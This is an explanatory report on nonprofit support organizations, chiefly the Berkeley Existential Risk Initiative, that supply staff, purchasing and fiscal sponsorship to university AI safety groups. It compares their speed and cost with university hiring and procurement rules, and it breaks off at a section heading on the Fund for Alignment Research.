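# Nonprofit support organizations for university AI safety groups

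## What a support organization does and how the first ones arose

A support organization is a nonprofit, legally separate from the university, that provides staff, services or money to a university research group. Some university groups that work on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, get part of their staff, purchases and spending money this way. The best documented support organization is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity that began in 2017 and, despite its name, is independent of the University of California, Berkeley. BERI helps researchers whose work it thinks is likely to reduce existential risks, which are risks that could end human civilization or permanently ruin its prospects. Its first major partner was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research center on the Berkeley campus led by the computer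 scientist Stuart Russell.

### One request, four parties

In a typical case, a professor might learn that a paper needs another month of experiments and that a good research assistant is available in two days. Few universities can hire anyone that quickly, because they usually have to classify the job, advertise it and pass the appointment through a personnel office. A one-month post may take administrators nearly as much work as a one-year post.

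So the professor writes to a support organization. Someone there checks that the work serves the charity's purpose and that money is available for this group. The organization then signs a contract with the assistant, sets up payment and handles the tax forms. The assistant starts on Thursday and takes daily direction from the professor.

The support organization holds the money and either employs the assistant or hires them as an independent contractor. The professor directs the research but does not sign the contract or pay the assistant. The university has signed nothing, but it employs the professor and owns the laboratory, computers and network accounts, so the assistant needs its consent to use them. The donor gave the money earlier, either for the support organization's general work or for this group specifically, and plays no part in choosing the assistant.

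In 2026 Elizabeth Cooper, BERI's executive director, advertised for a part-time assistant to Jaime Fernández Fisac's Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton. BERI would do the hiring. The job was remote, at 10 hours a week and $35 to $50 an hour, for an initial six months. Cooper expected to extend it if fundraising went well. Wages for those six months would total about $9,100 to $13,000, which is little money for a laboratory, but the job still requires a contract, a payroll entry and supervision.

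BERI calls its relationship with a group or project a collaboration. People like the Princeton assistant are embedded staff, whom the support organization employs or contracts but who work day to day with the university group. They can far outnumber the people who run the charity. *BERI is Hiring* (Cooper, 2024) explains that all of BERI's employees and contractors outside its small core work in the research groups it supports and have no role in running BERI. Civic Intelligence's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a republished copy of the charity's 2023 tax return, lists 30 employees. Some embedded staff were paid more than the executive director that year, including a policy analyst, two machine learning engineers and the two heads of a training program.

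BERI is a public charity, or 501(c)(3) after the section of the US tax code. It pays no income tax, its donors can deduct their gifts, and it must spend its money on charitable purposes. Discretionary funds are money that a group can spend on needs as they arise, within the limits of the donor's purpose and charity law. The professor in the example drew on such funds, and could not have spent them on a family holiday or on a project that the donor had excluded. Under a fiscal sponsorship agreement, a charity receives and manages money for a project that has no charitable status of its own, usually for a fee.

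The donor could also have paid the university. A university may accept outside money as a gift, which carries few obligations, or as a sponsored award, which carries deliverables, reporting and usually higher indirect costs (overhead, the share of a grant that the university charges for buildings and administration). Anyone judging a support organization therefore has to compare it with giving the same money to the university.

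The professor still has duties to the university. A conflict of interest is a financial or personal tie that could bias how someone carries out such duties, for example if the assistant were the professor's spouse. A conflict of commitment is outside work that takes time or loyalty owed to the university, for example if the professor spent two days a week managing the charity.

### The case for BERI in 2017

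Andrew Critch, a mathematician and full-time AI safety researcher, founded BERI, incorporated it in February 2017 and ran it as a volunteer. He has also worked as a research scientist at CHAI, and he still has a part-time appointment there, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking body he later set up. He has thus held positions at both the charity and the group it was first built to help, the sort of tie that universities ask their employees to disclose.

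Critch first asked for $50,000. On March 21, 2017, the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for projects meant to benefit the distant future, paid BERI $14,838.02. That was all the money the fund had then, and a donor group and a personal charitable account supplied the rest. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), the fund's manager argued that an organization outside any university could help several institutions and move faster than a university could. BERI had no results to examine yet, but the manager knew Critch, believed he could make it happen, and thought that a look back after a year or two would show how helpful BERI had been. The manager also admitted to not checking much whether someone else would have funded BERI.

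When BERI applied to Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder now called Coefficient Giving, its staff consisted of Critch, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and some contractors. It already had a few results, and its proposal described two jobs it had done for CHAI.

In one case, BERI hired an event coordinator for CHAI's first workshop, which was held at short notice and outside business hours, when Berkeley's own staff were not available to set it up. Gianna Kone, the university administrator who assisted Russell, wrote in support that the coordinator "was able to be there when nobody else could be." Kone also hoped for a lasting partner who knew Berkeley's contacts and policies and could fill such gaps again.

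The other was CHAI's website. Smitha Milli, an incoming computer science PhD student at Berkeley, had built and maintained it. BERI lent CHAI a professional web developer, who usually finished requests the same day. Milli wrote that the developer was much faster than she had been and needed almost no oversight, so she could focus more on research. CHAI was also trying to hire its own web contractor through the university, which could apparently provide this service, but slowly, so BERI provided it in the meantime.

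Both testimonials come from people BERI had helped, and BERI chose them to support a request for funding. They are good evidence that the help was quick and welcome, but they don't measure how many research hours it freed. BERI proposed to estimate that itself by asking researchers about time saved and interruptions avoided, and to share the figures with funders in confidence.

BERI also made a more general argument about hiring. It could "try before we buy" by giving several contractors short projects and offering a longer engagement only to the best. Trials typically ran for two months, and the budget allowed for several per role because BERI expected some people to turn out unreliable or hard to work with. A university can seldom do this because each appointment takes so much effort that it has reason to get the choice right the first time. Trials shift the risk to the worker, who may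 spend two months on one and then not be kept on. BERI recognized part of this problem and asked for 18 months of funding at once, because otherwise it could not promise good contractors even a year of work.

BERI's third argument was that academics have little incentive to do some of the work CHAI needed. CHAI wanted people to release its software for public use, rebuild published AI results in a form it could use, turn theoretical algorithms into working code and measure which performed best. BERI argued that such work does little for a young academic, whose career depends on written research. A contractor headed for industry, where finished products count, might be glad to have it on a résumé. BERI offered no data for the claim, though it fits what most people in computer science would say about how departments hire. If it is right, the problem would remain even if a university could hire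 immediately, because the people already in the laboratory have good reason to avoid the work. The Fund for Alignment Research, a nonprofit that started in 2022, took up much the same idea.

BERI also hoped that cheap and willing help would make researchers feel supported and keep them motivated. It imagined supplying office snacks, travel booking, ergonomic desks and more or less anything else a company might give its staff to keep them productive. A cautious funder or university auditor would probably scrutinize spending on snacks more closely than spending on engineers.

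The request was for $403,890. Of this, $162,490 would pay for BERI's core operations over a year and a half: a part-time deputy director, a part-time operations manager and a writer. The other $241,400, or about $13,400 a month, would pay for contractors for CHAI over the same period. BERI listed the contractor roles roughly in order of priority: a machine learning engineer, a generalist for odd jobs, an event coordinator, a typesetter for papers, a Python programmer and an illustrator. It reserved the right to move money between these roles as CHAI's needs changed. About 40% of the request would go to running BERI, which is a high share but expected for an organization with a single main client and no economies of scale. A further $245,810 would have bought more contract work for CHAI and others.

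In July 2017 Open Philanthropy granted exactly the basic sum. In *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, it explained that it had the "impression" that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly on technical, administrative and other support services. It valued BERI to the extent that BERI could provide those services to CHAI, and thought it plausible that other academic institutions would benefit later. Both funders therefore believed that an outside charity could act faster than a university. Neither published a comparison with the obvious alternative of paying the university for another administrator inside CHAI.

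### Grantmaker, then service provider

BERI soon took on a different job from placing assistants in university laboratories. In September 2017 it announced a grants program, whose first two awards gave $100,000 each to the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both nonprofits concerned with risks from AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records that an experimental program of computing grants followed on December 1. That month Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist and co-founder of Skype, donated about $5 million to the grants program. In January 2018 BERI awarded $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, to help it buy a permanent venue.

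This phase was short. In August 2019 BERI announced that other teams would take over Tallinn's grants to organizations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began that year with about $2 million from BERI's program, and it has organized much of Tallinn's giving since. BERI later listed its grantmaking as discontinued, although it still pays some grants as part of its collaborations.

The episode distorts BERI's early accounts, which Civic Intelligence has compiled from its tax returns:

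| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) | Net assets at year's end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 8.28 | 0.67 | 7.61 |
| 2018 | 1.67 | 3.84 | 5.44 |
| 2019 | 0.86 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| 2020 | 1.95 | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| 2021 | 2.80 | 2.45 | 2.37 |
| 2022 | 6.86 | 3.43 | 5.80 |
| 2023 | 7.27 | 6.95 | 6.12 |
| 2024 | 5.76 | 7.57 | 4.31 |

BERI spent about $8 million in its first three years. In May 2020 it said it had given university groups "over $1 million" in administrative and operational support. Most of the early money must have gone elsewhere, much of it in grants to other organizations. BERI's spending from 2020 onward is a better guide to what a support organization costs, with one large exception in 2023, discussed below.

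BERI has had few donors. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, it had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $5 million from others. Tallinn and the fund that distributes his money provided roughly half of the total.

After it was done with grantmaking, BERI looked for more universities to work with, and in 2020 it invited applications from academics anywhere. It had already worked with groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. In 2017, when BERI was starting out, the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research institute that ran from 2005 to 2024, had said that it too hoped to benefit from the charity's help. Open Philanthropy gave $150,000 in general support to help BERI establish new collaborations, and later added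 $70,000 to enlarge the group of collaborators that BERI took on in 2024.

By July 2023, BERI's list of partners included Stanford and MIT, and by its own count it had provided more than $6 million in support. In *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, Cooper (2023) offered free services that would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels." Common examples were equipment, software, food, an Uber account for travel, and experts to help with research. A university may refuse to pay for a rideshare account at all but does buy software, if slowly, so a professor seeking outside help should know whether the university won't provide something or is just slow to do so. The 2023 tax return adds Princeton and the University of Massachusetts Amherst to the list of partners.

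Sawyer Bernath took over leadership from Critch in 2020 and signed the tax return as executive director in November 2024. Cooper became deputy director in the spring of 2023 and held the top post by 2026. Critch remains as volunteer president.

The most recent change is in the kind of client. In its 2026 advertisement for a new deputy director, BERI says it provides "operational support and fiscal sponsorship" to university research groups and other projects. A fiscally sponsored project may have no university supporting it, in which case BERI handles all of its administration, not just the parts a university does badly.

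MATS, a ten-week research program that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, is an early example of BERI housing a whole program. BERI had MATS's two directors on its payroll, and in 2023 it spent $3.72 million on the program, more than half its total spending. That left less than half for everything else, including help for university laboratories. By the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, MATS had its own nonprofit to receive grants.

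The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant lists name a "receiving charity" for each award. In the 2026 round, BERI is the receiving charity for the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, with $19,000 from Tallinn and $310,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. BERI also receives money for the Oxford China Policy Lab, including $1,246,000 from Moskovitz, and $549,000 from the two men together for its own general support.

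Other university groups in the same round receive their money through their own universities. Cornell and Stanford, for example, are each the receiving charity for one of their own laboratories. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has had money by both routes. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $35,000 for the initiative, and in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $311,000 for it to Oxford's own development trust. This is only one case, but it suggests that a group need not commit permanently to one route and can keep an outside account for purchases that its university handles badly.

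### BERI's size in 2026

Cooper reported in 2026 that BERI supports more than 115 active collaborations across 15 countries. In July 2022, BERI had counted 22 research groups. The growth is large, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, since the newer one includes projects outside universities and Cooper did not define "active."

Few people do the central work, so how quickly BERI can help a professor depends on whether those people have time. In October 2024 BERI advertised for a deputy director, only the second time in five years that it had hired for its core staff. Cooper described the job using 12 months of her own time records. Direct support of collaborations (calls, hiring rounds, payments, purchases) took 35 percent of her time, general management 23 percent and finance 15 percent. About half of the work was unplanned, and much of that came from new requests. In one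 two-week stretch she logged 80 entries, the shortest one minute long. By 2026 she was describing the same post as equivalent to five or six jobs at a larger organization. BERI wanted a deputy who could run the whole charity within a year or two, and it expected to make several further hires.

In a summary of a BERI blog post called "Coming Up for Air," Cooper also wrote that BERI "exceeded $8.26M in grants in 2025." This probably means grants that BERI received, though it might mean the total value of grants under BERI's management. The tax returns strongly suggest that it doesn't mean grants that BERI made. In 2023 BERI took in $6.87 million in contributions and grants and paid out only $847,312 in grants, so paying out $8.26 million in 2025 would be a nearly tenfold increase in two years. It would also exceed BERI's total spending in 2024. The 2025 tax return should settle the question,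 because it lists contributions received and grants paid separately.

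## Deciding what the university itself can do

BERI has a small staff, and requests that a university could have handled take up their time. A group should therefore start by listing what it lacks and finding out which items its own university can supply. For each item, a lab manager can write down when the need last came up, how long the university took and where the request waited. The delay may have been caused by a rule, a busy administrator or a lack of money the group could use. An outside charity can often help with the last two, but a rule may apply no matter who pays, as with ethics approval for research on human subjects.

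In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (sawyer, 2022), Sawyer Bernath, who was running BERI at the time, gave typical examples of unmet needs, such as hiring a software engineer or copy editor, hiring a research assistant for a month on two days' notice, paying for monthly software subscriptions, paying contractors abroad, and buying from a supplier the university doesn't support. UC Berkeley and Oxford both publish procedures that cover most of this list.

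### Hiring

UC Berkeley normally fills staff jobs by open competition. Under the University of California's *PPSM-20* (2025), the staff recruitment policy for all UC campuses, a manager obtains formal authorization to recruit and writes a position description in which every qualification relates directly to the duties. The department then advertises the job with its pay scale and assesses all applicants against the same qualifications. The process is meant to make hiring fair. It lets other qualified people hear about the job even when a professor already has a good assistant in mind and may find the process pointless.

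How long hiring takes depends on the post. A Berkeley advertisement for a staff analyst, copied in AcademicJobs' *Non-Senate Academic Analyst (4856U) 85379* (2026), had to stay open for at least 14 calendar days. After interviews and an offer, the new employee must pass a criminal background check and prove eligibility to work, according to UC Berkeley's *The hiring process*. Research posts can take longer. UC Santa Cruz's *Hiring staff, students, & faculty* advises departments to allow three to four months for an open search for non-faculty academic staff. The department submits its paperwork at least four weeks before the advertisement opens, and the advertisement runs for at least 30 days, so about two months pass before anyone formally reviews an application.

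UC has quicker ways to hire temporary workers. It expects departments to hold a competition for "limited" appointments but requires one only if the job might exceed 1,000 hours in 12 months (25 weeks of full-time work). The Princeton job that BERI advertised was about 260 hours (10 hours a week for six months), so a UC campus could probably have filled a similar job without a competition. A department that ran a competition in the past six months may appoint another applicant from that pool if the new job has the same title and minimum qualifications. UC Santa Cruz also lets departments use a temporary staffing agency.

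For longer posts, a campus's chief human resources officer can waive the competition in special circumstances. Getting a waiver at UC's central office normally takes at least a week, and the hiring manager may not make even an informal offer before then, according to UCOP's *Waiver of Recruitment*. That is too slow for a professor who needs someone in two days, but it might suit one who can wait two or three weeks.

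The University of Oxford's *Planning a recruitment* makes the chair of each selection panel responsible for objective selection against the advertised criteria and for challenging bias. During a past recruitment freeze, Oxford told departments to look first at staff who were at risk of redundancy or near the end of a fixed-term contract, and to offer a suitable one the job before advertising it. Departments also needed their division's signature to replace someone who had left, and a central panel's approval for any other post. Lab managers can't lift a freeze, so they should ask whether one is in force before they promise anyone a start date.

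### Short contracts and payments abroad

Hiring a contractor avoids the recruitment process but requires other paperwork. UC Berkeley's *Order documentation and bidding guidelines* (2019) lists the documents that a buyer in the purchasing office may need. The department writes a statement of work that defines the services, the deliverables and who will own the results. The contractor supplies a dated proposal with prices, a conflict-of-interest form and proof of insurance. The department also fills out a worksheet to determine whether the person is a contractor or should be an employee. US tax law treats the two differently, and UC policy requires the department to finish the worksheet before it buys the service.

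Someone who has done this before can finish most of it in a few hours. The insurance may be a bigger obstacle for a student or freelancer on a small job. Berkeley offers uninsured suppliers a policy for about $500 a year, a quarter of the fee for a $2,000 website.

UC also limits contracting out, partly to protect its own employees. A department must give formal notice if a proposed contract would displace UC staff, and UC's central human resources and finance offices review it. Other restrictions cover work done by members of two union bargaining units. These rules are unlikely to affect a short contract for a machine learning engineer.

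Computing services can take longer because of security reviews. UC Santa Barbara asks departments to submit requests for IT-related services at least eight weeks ahead, because its security staff may need several weeks to collect a vendor's documents and assess the risk. The review protects university data, and a group that handles sensitive data should want one. Having an outside charity buy the same service doesn't remove the risk if the group connects it to university systems.

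Payments abroad are harder to plan for. Berkeley's checklist has no separate entry for foreign contractors, so a lab manager has to ask the payments office about tax withholding, sanctions checks and bank transfers before agreeing on a start date. A support organization has to deal with the same questions, but it has more practice with them if it already pays people in the country concerned.

### Purchasing

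The price limits on purchases are fairly generous, at least for private money. Berkeley's guidelines and University of Oxford's *Obtain quotations or tenders* set these requirements:

| University | Value of purchase | What the department needs |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, non-federal money | Up to $10,000 | A reasonable price |
| Berkeley, non-federal money | $10,000 to $100,000 | A reasonable price, and preferably three informal proposals |
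| Berkeley, any money | $100,000 or more a year | Formal bidding, unless an exemption applies |
| Oxford, supplier not on its preferred list | Under £2,500 | A confirmed price |
| Oxford, supplier not on its preferred list | £2,500 to £25,000 | Two written quotations |
| Oxford, any supplier | £25,000 to £125,000 | A formal request that aims for three written quotations |
| Oxford, any supplier | Over £125,000 | A full tender run by the central Purchasing Department |

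Oxford departments need no quotations to buy from a preferred supplier for less than £25,000. Berkeley departments spending federal money need three proposals for any purchase over $10,000. Berkeley's guidelines date from 2019, so a lab manager should check the current figures.

State law requires the University of California (UC) to hold formal bidding once a purchase reaches $100,000, so a dean or department chair cannot simply waive it. UC's *Systemwide Review of Proposed Presidential Policy BFB-BUS-43* (2026) contains the purchasing policy that UC has applied on an interim basis since January 2026. Under that policy, the interests of the people of California are paramount, and potential suppliers should get as much opportunity as feasible. Some bidding steps may take "weeks or months," according to the San Francisco campus's guide, *Procurement and Competitive Bidding*.

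Few AI safety groups will reach that limit often, except perhaps for computing. BERI's 2017 budget for contractors at CHAI was about $161,000 a year across six roles, so most of the contracts would have been below $100,000. UC forbids departments from splitting a purchase to avoid competition. An auditor would probably be suspicious of a group that paid for half of a $150,000 order and asked a charity to pay for the rest.

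Small purchases stall for other reasons, including contract terms and approvals. UC normally requires suppliers to accept its standard terms, and a buyer who uses the supplier's own agreement has to document why. Oxford departments have to refer high-risk terms to the Purchasing Department before committing. A company that sells a $20 monthly subscription is unlikely to negotiate its terms with a university. In July 2026, UC's San Francisco campus raised its limit for automatic approval from $500 to only $750, according to UCSF's *Threshold for BearBuy Requisitions Increasing July 1* (2026). Someone in the department still has to approve anything above that.

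### Travel and events

Universities usually book travel through an approved system or reimburse the traveler against receipts. The receipts let auditors see that the money was spent on university business and help show that a reimbursement is not taxable pay. UC Santa Cruz's *About Office of Research Business & Operations* describes a business team in the campus research office that processes travel and reimbursements and has some staff who approve event expenses. A group without a team like that may leave the forms to its professor or students.

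CHAI's first workshop had a different problem. The notice was short, and Berkeley's staff were unavailable outside business hours. A group that knows its dates several months ahead can ask the department to arrange staff for those hours. Outside help is more useful to a group that often organizes events at two weeks' notice.

### How much time administration takes

In early 2012, the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a program through which US federal agencies and research institutions work to reduce the paperwork on federal grants, surveyed principal investigators, the researchers who lead federally funded projects. Of its 119 member institutions, 99 took part, and 13,453 investigators (26 percent) responded. Schneider, Ness and colleagues (2014), in *2012 Faculty Workload Survey*, reported that investigators spent an average of 42 percent of their research time on the requirements that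 came with their projects. In a later round, the share was 44.6 percent at Virginia Commonwealth University and 46.6 percent in a comparison group, according to the university's slides (VCU, 2020).

These are researchers' own estimates, and those most annoyed by paperwork may have been the most likely to respond. The surveys also cover much that a support organization can't take over. One aim of the 2012 survey was to learn more about the burden of ethics review for human and animal research, and few AI laboratories do animal research. Federal grants carry obligations that private gifts do not. COGR, an association of US research institutions, reports in its *2024-2025 Year In Review* (2025) that federal agencies began to demand extra justification for payments in 2025, which created more than 53,000 hours of redundant work for institutions and agencies. A laboratory funded by gifts would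 avoid most of that work.

The UK government's *Independent Review of Research Bureaucracy* (2022), led by the university head Adam Tickell, looked at universities' own procedures as well as funders' demands. It drew on meetings across the UK and just over 250 responses to a call for evidence. Individuals named bureaucracy inside their own institutions more often than any other source of unnecessary work. Tickell traced much of this bureaucracy to universities' fear of risk, which led to long chains of approval. Universities that relied on general legal or administrative departments, rather than specialists in research contracts, often reported longer delays.

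Tickell did not estimate the cost, because nobody had agreed on how to define or measure "unnecessary" bureaucracy. Estimates depend heavily on the definition. The review cites a 2016 survey of 18,000 members of a UK university union, in which staff on research-only contracts said they spent about a third of their time on research but only 7 percent on general administration. That is far below the American figure of 42 percent, largely because the two surveys counted different things.

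The American surveys and the UK review are good evidence that many researchers spend a lot of time on administration, but they don't report separate results for AI safety groups. They also don't measure how long it takes to hire an assistant or approve a software subscription, or how much time an outside charity would save. A group would learn more about its own administrative burden from a dated record of its requests over a year.

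### Whether existential-risk research has more hurdles

In the same 2022 post, Bernath asked whether BERI's service would also help university researchers in global poverty or animal welfare. One reason to limit it to existential risk would be if that research, which in BERI's case is mostly about AI, met unusually many bureaucratic hurdles, perhaps because the researchers were always trying strange, unpublishable things that confuse university systems. Bernath wrote that this "seems unlikely to me."

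The list of needs supports Bernath, since any laboratory might want a copy editor, a web developer or a supplier that its university doesn't use. Delays could do more harm in AI research because its topics move fast and it competes with companies for engineers, but biology and economics departments also lose people to industry. Nobody has compared hiring or purchasing times across fields, so the question is still open.

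Bernath also suggested that existential risk might have more high-impact work at universities than other fields do. Peter Wildeford, who replied to the post, had a rough impression that this was true within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Another commenter pointed out that J-PAL, a network of researchers who study poverty, probably provides some similar support already. If that is right, the hurdles are ordinary, and BERI exists because donors cared about this field and its researchers worked at universities. An experienced administrator in another department would then probably have solved most of a new group's problems before.

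### Remedies inside the university

The simplest remedy is an administrator who knows the rules. This person can start a job advertisement before the professor thinks of it, keep a list of approved suppliers and notice when a temporary appointment would do. Berkeley already has a shared office of this kind, the Engineering Research Support Organization, which serves engineering, computing and several large research centers, according to UC Berkeley's *ERSO Contracts & Grants Supervisor (6216U) Job 75415*. UC Berkeley's *Research Administrator 2* (2021) reported that the office supported more than 240 faculty members with over $182 million in research awards. An office of that size has a lot of expertise, but a small group's request may wait behind many others. A group with enough money can pay for its own manager, who still has to follow university rules but works only on that group's requests.

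A shared pool of research staff could provide an assistant at two days' notice, because the university would already employ them. The psychiatry department at the University of Colorado runs such a pool. Ariefdjohan explains in *'Ride-sharing' in Research* that faculty members request help and the department sends a research specialist. One assistant worked for five faculty members at once, on tasks such as building databases, recruiting participants and preparing regulatory applications. Faculty members pay only for the time they use, which helps early-career researchers who may not need an assistant all year.

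Ariefdjohan directs the pool and describes it as a success but gives no figures for costs, waiting times or research output. The model also depends on enough faculty members needing similar skills. One AI safety professor can't support a pool alone, but a computer science department could probably keep two or three research engineers busy across several laboratories. The department would have to pay the engineers for any weeks when no laboratory needed them.

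A gift account, which holds donations to the university for a group's use, solves a narrower problem by giving the group money that isn't tied to one project's budget, often with lower indirect costs than a grant. At Berkeley it also avoids the federal rule on three proposals. But the university is still the buyer and the employer, so its rules on recruitment, contractors and purchasing still apply. A professor with $100,000 in a gift account but no administrator may wait as long for an assistant as before.

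Universities can also change their procedures. On September 1, 2026, UC Riverside raised the limit for routine, low-risk purchases that departments can make themselves from $10,000 to $15,000 (Suguitan and Meadows, 2026, *New $15K Departmental Purchasing Threshold & Campus Procurement Policy Effective 9/1*). Tickell recommended that universities let research managers give more approvals themselves and adopt "trusted funder" policies, under which a university starts recruiting or buying once a reliable funder announces an award, without waiting for the signed contract. This could save weeks for a group with the same few donors every year, and the university would lose money only if a grant fell through.

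The University of Southampton built an online system for ethics review that assigns reviewers based on a project's risk. According to the UK review, the system saves more than £150,000 a year in academic and administrative time and greatly reduces waiting times. An outside charity could not have made this change, because only the university can run its own ethics review.

### Sorting the list

The table below is a starting point for a group that has asked its department about each need. A university with a good shared office may be able to do some of the work listed for an outside organization.

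| Need | Who can meet it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A staff post for a year or more | University | There is time for fair, open recruitment |
| Equipment that will stay in the laboratory | University | It has to insure and maintain it |
| Routine purchases from approved suppliers | University | The process is usually quick enough |
| Services that handle sensitive university data | University | Its security staff have to assess the risk |
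| An assistant for a month, at two days' notice | Outside body | Recruitment or a waiver takes too long |
| Short trials of several contractors | Outside body | Each contract repeats the university's paperwork |
| Contractors abroad | Outside body, if it already pays people there | Experience with foreign payments |
| Software or suppliers the university won't accept | Outside body, if university rules allow their use | It can agree to different terms |
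| Event staff at short notice or outside business hours | Outside body | University staff may be unavailable |
| Faculty posts | No outside body | Only the university can appoint its faculty |
| Student admission | No outside body | Only the university can admit students |
| Ethics approval for university research | No outside body | The university is responsible for the research |

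## Choosing a form of support and working out its cost

If a university can't meet every need on a group's list, the group has five main ways to get outside help. They differ mostly in who signs the contracts and how much of the administration the group does itself.

| Form | Who is legally responsible | Who decides | Time to start | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free services from a body such as BERI | The support organization | The professor asks and the organization approves | Perhaps months to join, then days for a simple request | A group with small, irregular needs |
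| A grant to the support organization, earmarked for one laboratory | The support organization | The donor sets the purpose and the professor chooses within it | As long as the donor takes | A group with a willing donor and a known need |
| Fiscal sponsorship | Usually the sponsor, depending on the legal model | The project's leaders, within limits set by the sponsor | A few weeks, or many months if the sponsor is full | A program with its own budget and manager |
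| A partner nonprofit that hires researchers | The partner nonprofit | The partner picks whom to help and manages the staff | As long as it takes to recruit someone suitable | A professor who needs engineers but can't recruit or train them |
| The group's own nonprofit | The nonprofit and its board | The board | Several months at least | Several groups with secure, long-term funding |

### Free services from BERI

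BERI has recruited university groups through open calls. BERI (2022) invited research groups and individuals working on "longtermist" projects, meant to benefit the distant future, to apply by June 26. The next call, *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, appeared on July 14, 2023, with a deadline of August 31. BERI encouraged university-affiliated research groups and individual academics to apply if their research fitted its mission "to improve human civilization's long-term prospects for survival and flourishing."

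BERI needs this check because it is a charity. An image compression laboratory may wait as long for a web developer as an AI safety laboratory does, but BERI would find it hard to justify paying for the image compression laboratory's developer.

The word "trial" suggests that BERI did not promise permanent support at the outset. The call did not specify how long the trial would last or the standard for passing it. A professor who joins on these terms should ask about both before relying on BERI for anyone's wages.

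The number of places depended on donors as well as the quality of the applicants. In October 2023, a few weeks after applications closed, Open Philanthropy awarded BERI $70,000, which let it take more groups into its 2024 cohort. A professor who applied that summer may therefore have waited until around the new year to start. BERI (2024) reported that it had taken on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any earlier year. At that time, it worked with 37 university groups and had two full-time core staff.

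This route is probably still open in 2026, but perhaps not through a yearly call. The EA Forum's list of posts about BERI has no call for collaborators between the 2023 one and early 2025. But the number of collaborations has grown a lot since then, and BERI expects its next deputy director to "evaluate and support promising new projects and partnerships." An interested professor could write to BERI, describe two or three specific needs and ask whether it has room.

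The professor should also ask where the money for wages would come from. BERI expects its deputy director to raise funds for its collaborations, so it may provide its own staff's time for free but need a donor to pay an assistant like the one at Princeton.

### A grant earmarked for one laboratory

A donor can give BERI money for a named group. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $250,000 to hire machine learning engineers, temporarily or permanently, for its work with CHAI. It had talked to professors and students and concluded that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. BERI would be responsible for the contracts, and CHAI could count on the money without having to compete with BERI's other collaborators for it.

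Much smaller sums can also be useful. In September 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $30,000 over three years for the Algorithmic Alignment Group, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads at MIT. At the hourly rates BERI offered for the Princeton job, $10,000 a year would pay an assistant for about four or five hours a week. Few universities would create a position for so few hours, but the assistant could handle regular small tasks.

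But the group can't easily move the money when its needs change. If CHAI had found an engineer through the university and then needed an event coordinator, it would have had to ask the donor. A group that has a choice should ask for a broad purpose such as "research activities," the wording of Open Philanthropy's $35,000 grant for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

### Fiscal sponsorship

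A fiscal sponsor is better suited to a project that already has money and someone to run it. Lawyers identify several models of fiscal sponsorship by letter, and two are most relevant here.

Under Model A, or comprehensive sponsorship, the project becomes part of the sponsor. The sponsor holds the money, signs the contracts, employs or engages the staff and is legally responsible for them. Under Model C, the project stays separate and keeps its own contracts, staff and liabilities. Donors give to the sponsor, which then makes grants to the project. The International Documentary Association (IDA), which sponsors films this way, calls this a "pre-approved grant relationship" in its *General Information FAQ*.

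Model C is awkward for a university laboratory, which normally has no legal existence apart from the university. A grant from the sponsor to the laboratory goes to the university, which can apply its own rules and charges. The professor could set up a company to receive the grant instead, but would then have to run it and explain it to the university. A laboratory that wants to avoid university purchasing and hiring will therefore usually want something close to Model A.

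Model A costs more than Model C because the sponsor does more. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) gives typical fees of 10 to 15 percent for Model A and 4 to 9 percent for Model C. Some sponsors charge less. Convergence Analysis, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and governance and hosts a few outside teams, asks for about 7 percent of what a project spends, according to its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. It promises a decision within two weeks of an introductory call, but it accepts only projects that will start within six months, have strong funding prospects and spend at least $100,000 a year. Hadfield-Menell's $10,000 a year is well below that minimum.

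A sponsor's fee may not cover the help a professor wanted. Convergence Analysis receives grants, pays people, files the tax forms and keeps the books, but the project has to find the funding and recruit and manage its own team. Code for Science & Society (CS&S) offers comprehensive sponsorship, and its *Fiscal Sponsorship Fees* lists more services, including payroll, insurance, contract review, monthly accounts and a reply to inquiries within one business day. Projects still have to find and interview candidates and organize their own events. BERI has helped its collaborators with both. A laboratory with nobody to do this work may find that a cheap sponsor saves it very little time.

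Even a good sponsor may have no room for new projects. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, had five full-time staff for this work in 2023 and sponsored seven projects, including the AI research organizations Apollo Research and Epoch. It expected to have room for new projects in early 2024, but in its later *Special Projects Expression of Interest*, it expected none before about late September. That would have been too late for a professor whose grant started in March.

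Rethink Priorities tells founders that they keep their autonomy and the authority to make decisions. Founders can have that authority over the research and most spending, but the sponsor must keep control of how it collects and distributes the money. New Media Rights, a legal aid program at California Western School of Law, advises research projects to find out how a sponsor uses that control, ideally by talking to other projects the sponsor hosts. Some sponsors also restrict which donors a project can accept money from.

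The agreement should cover what happens when the project leaves. Researchers may count as the sponsor's employees, and an employer usually owns what its employees create unless they agree otherwise in writing. New Media Rights therefore recommends listing the code, data and designs that a project brings with it, and settling in advance who will own new work, equipment bought with sponsored funds and the project's name. CS&S lets departing projects take their intellectual property with them. Ownership is harder to settle when a professor is involved because the university may also have a claim, so the project, sponsor and university should agree before anyone writes code.

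### The Fund for Alignment Research

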